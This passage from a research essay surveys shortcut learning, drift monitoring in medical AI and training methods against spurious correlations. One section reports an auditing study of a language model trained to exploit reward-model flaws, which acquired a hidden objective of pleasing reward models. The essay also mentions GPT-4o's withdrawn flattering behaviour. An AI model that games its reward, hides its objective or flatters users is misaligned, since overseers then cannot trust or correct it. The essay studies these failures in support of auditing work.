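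Such a test can raise an alarm even when the model hasn't got worse. Suppose a hospital compares 100,000 patients from last year with 100,000 from this year and finds that their average age has risen from 50.0 to 50.3. If ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 5,000 comparisons, so the test raises an alarm, but the model probably works as well as before. A hospital that tests 200 inputs every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, can also expect about ten false alarms a month. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit the share of false alarms when many tests run at once.

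The same drift can have different causes. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Its records show a drop in listening. If people really are listening less, more of them will leave. But the software may have failed to match some users with their listening history and filled in zeros, in which case those users are no more likely to leave than before.

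Developers sometimes estimate a model's current accuracy by reweighting old cases with known outcomes to match the current mix of users. For example, a model that predicts which listeners will leave a service may have been wrong about 30% of inactive listeners and 10% of active ones. If half the listeners now appear inactive, the estimated error is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. This works if those listeners really are inactive. If a software fault has hidden their activity, the model will wrongly predict that many loyal listeners are about to leave, and its error could be far higher than 20%.

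Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far two estimation methods were from the model's true F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. Optimal transport, the second method, assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes haven't:

| What changed | Error if we assume nothing changed | Error with reweighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
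| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when both things changed at once, both methods did worse than assuming no change. Developers therefore need to know what caused a shift before they can estimate its effect, and they can't determine that cause from the inputs alone.

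Harm without drift is the more serious problem for biased labels. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost may see the same kinds of patients with the same costs year after year. Neither a test of the inputs nor a test of how accurately the program predicts cost will then find anything. D3M wouldn't help either, because its alternative answers all come from training on the same cost labels and share their bias. All these monitors use the system's condition at release as their baseline.

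Some shortcuts can escape detection in a similar way. If half of the army's new photographs were sunny, as in the training data, but the weather no longer correlated with the presence of tanks, the network could do no better than chance while a monitor that tracked brightness showed no change.

### Hiding the part that should matter

Researchers can also test the model directly by hiding the part of an image it should need. If the model still does well, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset. They covered the lungs with a rectangle, which removed a large part of the image, and trained networks on what remained.

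The networks still did better than a simple model that knew only the patient's year of birth, sex and the angle of the X-ray. Their AUC was 0.74 compared with 0.60 for pneumonia, and at least 0.85 compared with 0.72 for fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. A radiology resident looked at 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs hidden and recognised two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible in the image.

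This is strong evidence that the networks used information outside the lungs, but some of that information may be relevant. For example, fluid around the lungs can show at the edge of the covered area. The poor results on lungs alone are harder to interpret, because a network trained on complete X-rays had never seen images like these. Sourget and colleagues present masking as a way to assess the risk of shortcuts, with further analysis needed to confirm them.

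They then ran the same test on photographs of the back of the eye, using networks trained to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the size of the hollow at its centre (the cup) with the size of the whole disc. A network given complete photographs had an AUC of 0.68. One given only the disc scored 0.78, and one given everything except the disc scored 0.58, not far above chance. We would expect these results if the networks were using the right part of the image.

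In a further test, Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network was evidently treating a larger disc as a sign of disease, although disc size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma. Disc size varies between populations, so this shortcut could lead to worse diagnoses for some groups. On photographs from another collection, the same network's AUC was only 0.53, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The evidence is less direct for the network trained on complete photographs, because the researchers didn't resize the disc in those.

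### What a heat map can miss

Another way to look for shortcuts is with heat maps, or saliency maps, like the one that revealed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides patches of an image and calculates how much each contributes to the answer. In some X-rays, the method highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. A doctor can easily recognise this as a shortcut, because the two often occur together but a pacemaker doesn't cause the heart to grow.

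In the glaucoma photographs, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, where a doctor would look. But a heat map can't show whether the network is comparing the cup with the disc or just measuring the disc. It also explains one image at a time, so it may miss a cue spread across every image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. In X-rays with the lungs hidden, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge where the researchers could see no reason for the network's prediction.

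Heat maps are better for suggesting shortcuts than for ruling them out. To confirm a shortcut, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the model's prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

### Searching for shortcuts in text and sound

Masking works when researchers know which part of the input should matter, but this is often unclear for a sentence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest possible shortcuts, each written as a short piece of code that checks for a pattern, such as the word "never". The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in both of two separate parts of the training data. A language model then edits sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the system measures whether the classifier's answer shifts.

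The last step matters because a pattern can predict the label even if the classifier doesn't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in MNLI, the older test of whether one sentence implies another. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, and a later model, RoBERTa, on six. One pattern was a word such as "always" in the first sentence and a word such as "never" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high with this pattern, but neither model relied on it.

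Nobody knows how many shortcuts the models use, so nine out of ten isn't a detection rate. The closest thing to a detection rate comes from a dataset of online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of eight known groups of people. The system found six without being given a list of groups, and missed "male" and "female".

To test for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews, where words like "excellent" predict the label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. The system reported none of 13 such patterns as shortcuts. The test was fairly easy because each edit had to preserve the opinion, so other words expressing it probably remained. The method can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as code, such as style or topic. It also often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each.

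In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves, which gave them a better way to count hits. They trained one classifier on clips in which applause always came with laughter, and four others on similar pairs. Four of the five learned the shortcut. For example, the classifier for liquid sounds had a recall (the share of clips it gets right, averaged over liquid and non-liquid clips) of 0.85 when a woman was speaking in the background and 0.58 without the speech. The fifth, trained on clips of dogs with ticking clocks, didn't learn to depend on the clock.

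The method silences short pieces of a recording to find the moments that most affect the classifier's answer. Six audio models describe those moments in words, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur. It reports a concept only if at least three of the six support it.

The method identified the planted cue for three of the four shortcuts. It reported only a "continuous sound" for the fourth, birds with wind, though someone who listened to the clips might still have recognised the wind. It reported no planted cue for the dog classifier or for five others trained on clean data. But it did report "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs, because the audio models had misidentified sounds in the clips. An auditor who didn't know which cues had been planted might have mistaken these for shortcuts, so the false-alarm rate in practice would be higher than zero in six.

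### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

With large language models, auditors may not know what kind of fault to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an unwanted objective without being told what it was. The researchers first taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

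Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the data and using tools that break the model's internal activity into recognisable features. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not discover the objective.

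This suggests that access matters a lot, but four teams are too few to show how much. The result also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which contained the documents about reward models' flaws. A wrong objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Most outside researchers who test commercial models have only the access the fourth team had.

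### Do errors correct themselves?

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that a system that keeps learning will correct itself through its own errors. This is convincing when mistakes are easy to see and the correct answer follows quickly. If the agent in CoinRun kept training after the coin had moved, it would run to the wall, get no reward, and could learn from the error. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the flattery was so obvious.

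In other cases, the mistake is recorded as a correct answer. Suppose a program that has learned to look for chest drains overlooks 100 untreated patients with a collapsed lung. If the hospital later discovers and corrects 30 of these mistakes, the next training set will contain 30 such X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" and 70 labelled "healthy". Even a network that could recognise this kind of X-ray perfectly would learn to give it a 30% chance of pneumothorax, and a program that reports only chances above 50% would still miss these patients. Retraining fixes the problem only if the hospital corrects most of the mistakes. The sepsis labels have the same weakness, because a patient whom the program missed and nobody treated counts as a patient without sepsis.

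The history of Epic's program only partly supports Branwen. The program did improve, and the second version addressed the earlier criticisms of its method. But the problems came to light only when researchers compared the program's scores with outcomes, three years after its release. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

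### What regulators ask for

Regulators expect developers to monitor medical AI after release, but much of what they have published is advice. Dolin and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software emphasises continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology also makes monitoring after deployment central to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. But the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system for every device they sell, including software that counts as a medical device. In the United States, practice lags well behind the guidance. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance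 after deployment.

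## What can be done during training?

If developers know which shortcut to expect, they can usually make a network rely on it much less by changing the data or the training objective. If they don't know, they can train the system to find several rules that fit the data, or to ask for help with unfamiliar inputs. These methods are less dependable, and they all need someone to give trustworthy answers in at least some cases that distinguish the intended concept from the shortcut.

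### Randomising and balancing the data

To follow Dietterich's advice to randomise, the army in the tank story could have tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to put tanks in the wood. With enough mornings, neither the weather, the roll of film nor the angle of the sun would have predicted the label. But developers can only randomise what they control. They can choose when to photograph a vial of insects, but not where cows graze or which hospital a patient goes to.

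Developers who know the shortcut can balance the data they have already collected. In the collection of 1,000 cow and camel photographs, 950 show the animal on the expected background and 50 don't. Developers can discard 900 of the 950 ordinary photographs, or keep them all and count each of the 50 exceptions 19 times.

In the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on balanced data did best in Indiana but worst on the held-out test. A developer who relied on the held-out test would have rejected balancing.

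Balancing the labels isn't enough. A model trained on equal numbers of cow and camel photos can still identify cows by the grass they stand on. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that label-balanced sampling reduced accuracy on a set of intensive care records. The lowest accuracy for any patient group fell from 72.1% to 45.6%, and average accuracy fell too.

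### Making the missing examples

Developers can also create distinguishing cases, for instance by pasting a cow onto a photograph of a desert and keeping the label "cow". They have to know which part of the picture is the cow and that the new background doesn't change the right answer.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's behaviour to choose which parts of a training picture to edit. The method looks for regions, such as a swan's head, whose removal pushes the network towards a wrong answer. It fills those regions with blurred or averaged colour, keeps the label, and trains the network on the edited picture, so that the network has to learn to use the neck and wings as well. For one model, the paper reports gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects.

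This method doesn't need a list of shortcuts, but the altered picture must still match its label. If an edit removed the swan and left only the lake, training would teach the network to label lakes as swans. Chen and colleagues filter out edits that destroy the picture's meaning, so the method is safe only if the filter catches those edits.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a small group counts for little. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and minimised the loss of whichever group had the highest. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g for a network with weights θ, and π_g is that group's share of the data, the two objectives are

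ordinary training: minimise Σ π_g × L_g(θ)

group-robust training: minimise max_g L_g(θ)

In the cow example, a rule based on background gets every ordinary photograph right and every exception wrong, while a rule based on shape gets 10% of each group wrong. The background rule has the lower average error (5% against 10%), but group-robust training favors the shape rule because its worst-group error is 10%, compared with 100% for the background rule.

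The method gives each group a weight. At each update, it multiplies the weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the weights start equal, η is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2.99 for the exceptions and 0.05 for the ordinary photographs. After ten updates, the exceptions have about 19 times the weight of the ordinary photographs.

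The new objective can fail with large networks because they can memorise the exceptions. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land. Once a network has memorised those, its loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves the new objective nothing to improve. On CelebA, group-robust training at first did no better than ordinary training, with 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could memorise the data, group-robust training reached 88.3% and ordinary training reached only 25.0%.

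They also compared it with simply sampling every group equally often. These are the worst-group accuracies after tuning:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling failed on the sentence pairs, apparently because it overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the others. Group-robust training can avoid this because it keeps adjusting how much weight each group gets. The minimax regret method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies a similar idea to agents, but replaces the list of groups with an adversary that searches for bad cases.

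A list of groups can be incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that there is always at least one group whose omission makes the method either unnecessary, because ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or risky, because some solution that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The proof doesn't establish how often real omissions do harm. In a related case, the length penalty corrected for one known bias but worsened another, making a language model more overconfident.

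### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022) found that a network can extract the right features and then give them too little weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird. The network got 38.4% right in the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

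Their remedy is to leave the earlier layers alone and fit new weights w and a new constant b on a small balanced set of m examples. With z(x) for the features of picture x and labels y of +1 or −1, the new layer minimises

(1/m) × Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w · z(xᵢ) + b)))

This takes minutes and works better on examples the network hasn't trained on. Tsoy and Konstantinov later found that the last layer loses much of the useful information, which fits this well.

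The method can't recover a feature the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, they could still read the intended feature from the network if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it showed a car or a truck.

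### Current results

Gourabathina and colleagues ran or collected results for 24 existing methods and their own, MARLA. MARLA starts with an ordinary network and a fifth of the training data, which the network hasn't seen. It weights each of those examples in proportion to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. If γ is 5, an example with p at 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with p at 0.9. MARLA then finds the few directions among the network's features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the scores only along those directions.

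The table gives worst-group accuracy when developers have no group labels, and when they have them only for choosing settings such as when to stop:

| Method | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, labels for tuning | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice (trains again with extra copies of its mistakes) | 71.2% | 86.7% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
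| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | – | 73.7% | – |
| Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | 91.0% | – | 81.9% | – |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 85.0% |

The best Waterbirds scores are about the same as the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached in 2019. The progress has been in how little developers need to know, since group-robust training required a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice shows how much that knowledge can matter even for a method that seems not to need it. Without group labels for tuning, its CelebA score was worse than that of ordinary training. (Some of the figures come from the methods' original papers, so small differences mean little.)

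Several methods that work on benchmarks failed on medical data. On records of patients with acute heart problems, ordinary training reached 93.3% in the worst group. Without group labels, Just Train Twice scored only 67.2%, and a method that retrains the last layer with extra weight on mistakes scored 52.7%. MARLA reached 94.2%, but this 0.9-point gain was smaller than the variation between its runs. Its improvement on the intensive care records, from 72.1% to 78.2%, is more convincing.

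### Asking about wind before brains

These methods need a list of groups, or at least some examples on which the shortcut fails. Soares worried about dimensions that the training data didn't cover at all. He wanted a system that could find such dimensions itself and ask its operators about them, a task he called ambiguity identification. For example, a system trained on happy people should detect that its training data contains no happy-looking figures without brains, and ask whether the brain matters.

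A system that asks about everything its dataset leaves open will have an enormous number of questions. Soares imagined one that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks about brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. If the data leave 1,000 features open and the system asks about ten a day in random order, it will take 50 days on average to reach the question about brains.

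To ask its questions in a sensible order, the system has to know roughly what people care about, which is what it was supposed to learn. Soares suggested studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. He also pointed out that a system with a good model of humans might already have the information it needs, and that the difficulty would be getting it to use that information correctly. A current language model would probably ask about brains before wind, which makes his example less worrying but doesn't help with a dimension that neither the model nor its operators recognise as important.

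In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues restated the problem in machine learning terms in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using a version of the tank story with Soviet and American tanks. In their version, the classifier should notice that it has no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them. They discussed an existing framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), in which the learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far, answers only when all of those rules agree, and otherwise asks a person.

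Such a learner never gives a wrong answer if one of the candidate rules is correct and the person answers its questions correctly. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with 1,000 candidate rules asks at most 999 questions. But efficient methods of this kind exist only for simple sets of rules, not for neural networks. The guarantee also fails if none of the candidate rules is correct.

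### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues raised a related problem for systems that make things. Suppose developers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and ask it to produce screwdrivers. The simplest concept that fits these examples may include extremely small screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest concept that fits includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers shown, so the system can't make anything new. Taylor and colleagues wanted a concept between these two, which they called a conservative concept.

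One suggestion from Taylor and colleagues was to use conservative concepts, which include only unambiguous cases. For the tank photographs, a picture would count as a tank only if it showed a tank in sunshine. A system that has to produce a picture of a tank could safely use this concept, because it would produce a tank in sunshine, but a detector that used it would miss every tank under cloud. Conservative concepts therefore suit a system that searches for one good option, as in Soares's animatronics example, better than one that has to classify every input. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that there is a single natural notion of a conservative concept.

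### Two rules and one photograph

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to train one neural network with several output layers, called heads, each of which learns its own rule. All the heads must fit the labelled data, but training also pushes them to give unrelated answers on a set of new, unlabelled cases. A person then labels a few of the cases on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of these right.

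Suppose the army has 200 labelled photographs, 100 of tanks in sunshine and 100 of empty woods under cloud. One head learns "sunny means tank" and the other learns to recognise tanks, and both classify all 200 correctly. The army also has 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 for each combination of weather and tank. The heads agree on the sunny tanks and the cloudy empty woods, and disagree on the other 50. Someone labels one of those 50, a photograph of a tank under cloud, as "tank". Only the tank head classified it correctly, so the army keeps that head.

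Choosing a photograph that the heads disagree on saves a lot of labelling when such photographs are rare. If the heads disagreed on only 1% of new photographs, someone choosing at random would have to label 69 to have an even chance of including one they disagree on.

To separate the heads, Lee and colleagues add a penalty for mutual information, which measures how much you can infer about one head's answers from the other's. On the new photographs, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69, if both heads classify by the weather, and zero if one classifies by the weather and the other by the tanks. Rewarding disagreement directly would be a mistake, because a head that gave the opposite of the weather head's answer on every new photograph would disagree completely while still depending only on the weather. The penalty rules out such a head because its mutual information with the weather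 head is also 0.69.

On a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training data, the method reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained in the ordinary way. With four labels from the new data, it did better than last-layer retraining and one other method did with 128. But on the standard CelebA benchmark it reached only 55.0%, hardly better than guessing. It also can't work if tanks and sunshine still go together in the new photographs, because the heads then have no case on which to differ.

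The single label in the tank example eliminates the weather rule but doesn't prove the other one right, because a head that had learned to detect tracks in the mud would also match that label. A person can choose only among the rules the network has found. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, which did well in the 2026 comparison, also trains a varied set of classifiers but uses them together, so nobody has to choose.

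### Agents that ask for help

An agent can ask for help while it is working. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained with coins in random places, chose the next action. In one set of tests, the first agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for instance when no action had a high probability.

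Asking for help improved the results even when the agent rarely did it. But the agent hardly ever asked when it came across the misplaced coin, and usually asked at the far wall, after it had run past. Asking at random moments worked better because some of the help came early enough. A separate program that looked for unusual features in the agent's internal activity did only about as well as random asking.

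To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A program given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A program given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had some influence on their agent. But an agent that has barely learned to represent the coin can't recognise that the coin is in an unusual place.

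A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control to an expert in 19 games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking for help at random, with a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, policies trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

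Developers can't rehearse with the real expert or in the real new conditions, so Danesh and colleagues paired a poorly trained copy of the agent with the fully trained one, which played the expert. Methods that used this rehearsal to choose their settings performed best in 14 of the 19 tasks. All the experts in the study were programs that were good at the task, and each request for help carried a fixed penalty, so the study didn't test human experts, who make mistakes and get tired of questions.

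### Where the answers come from

A small number of trustworthy answers can be enough to choose between two rules. Suppose a person labels 16 cases on which the rules disagree, with a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least half the labels are wrong is less than one in 10,000. KWIK learning is more sensitive to errors, because a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct rule.

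Training methods help less when the labels are consistently wrong. Group-robust training on the biased cost labels would have corrected little, because the program already predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The remedy in that case was to change the label. Tie training for language models also depends on trustworthy judgements.

In the vault example, the method of Lee and colleagues might well produce both the truthful reporter and the one that imitates human beliefs. But if the person choosing between them can't tell that the diamond is a fake, they will mislabel the example and select the wrong reporter.
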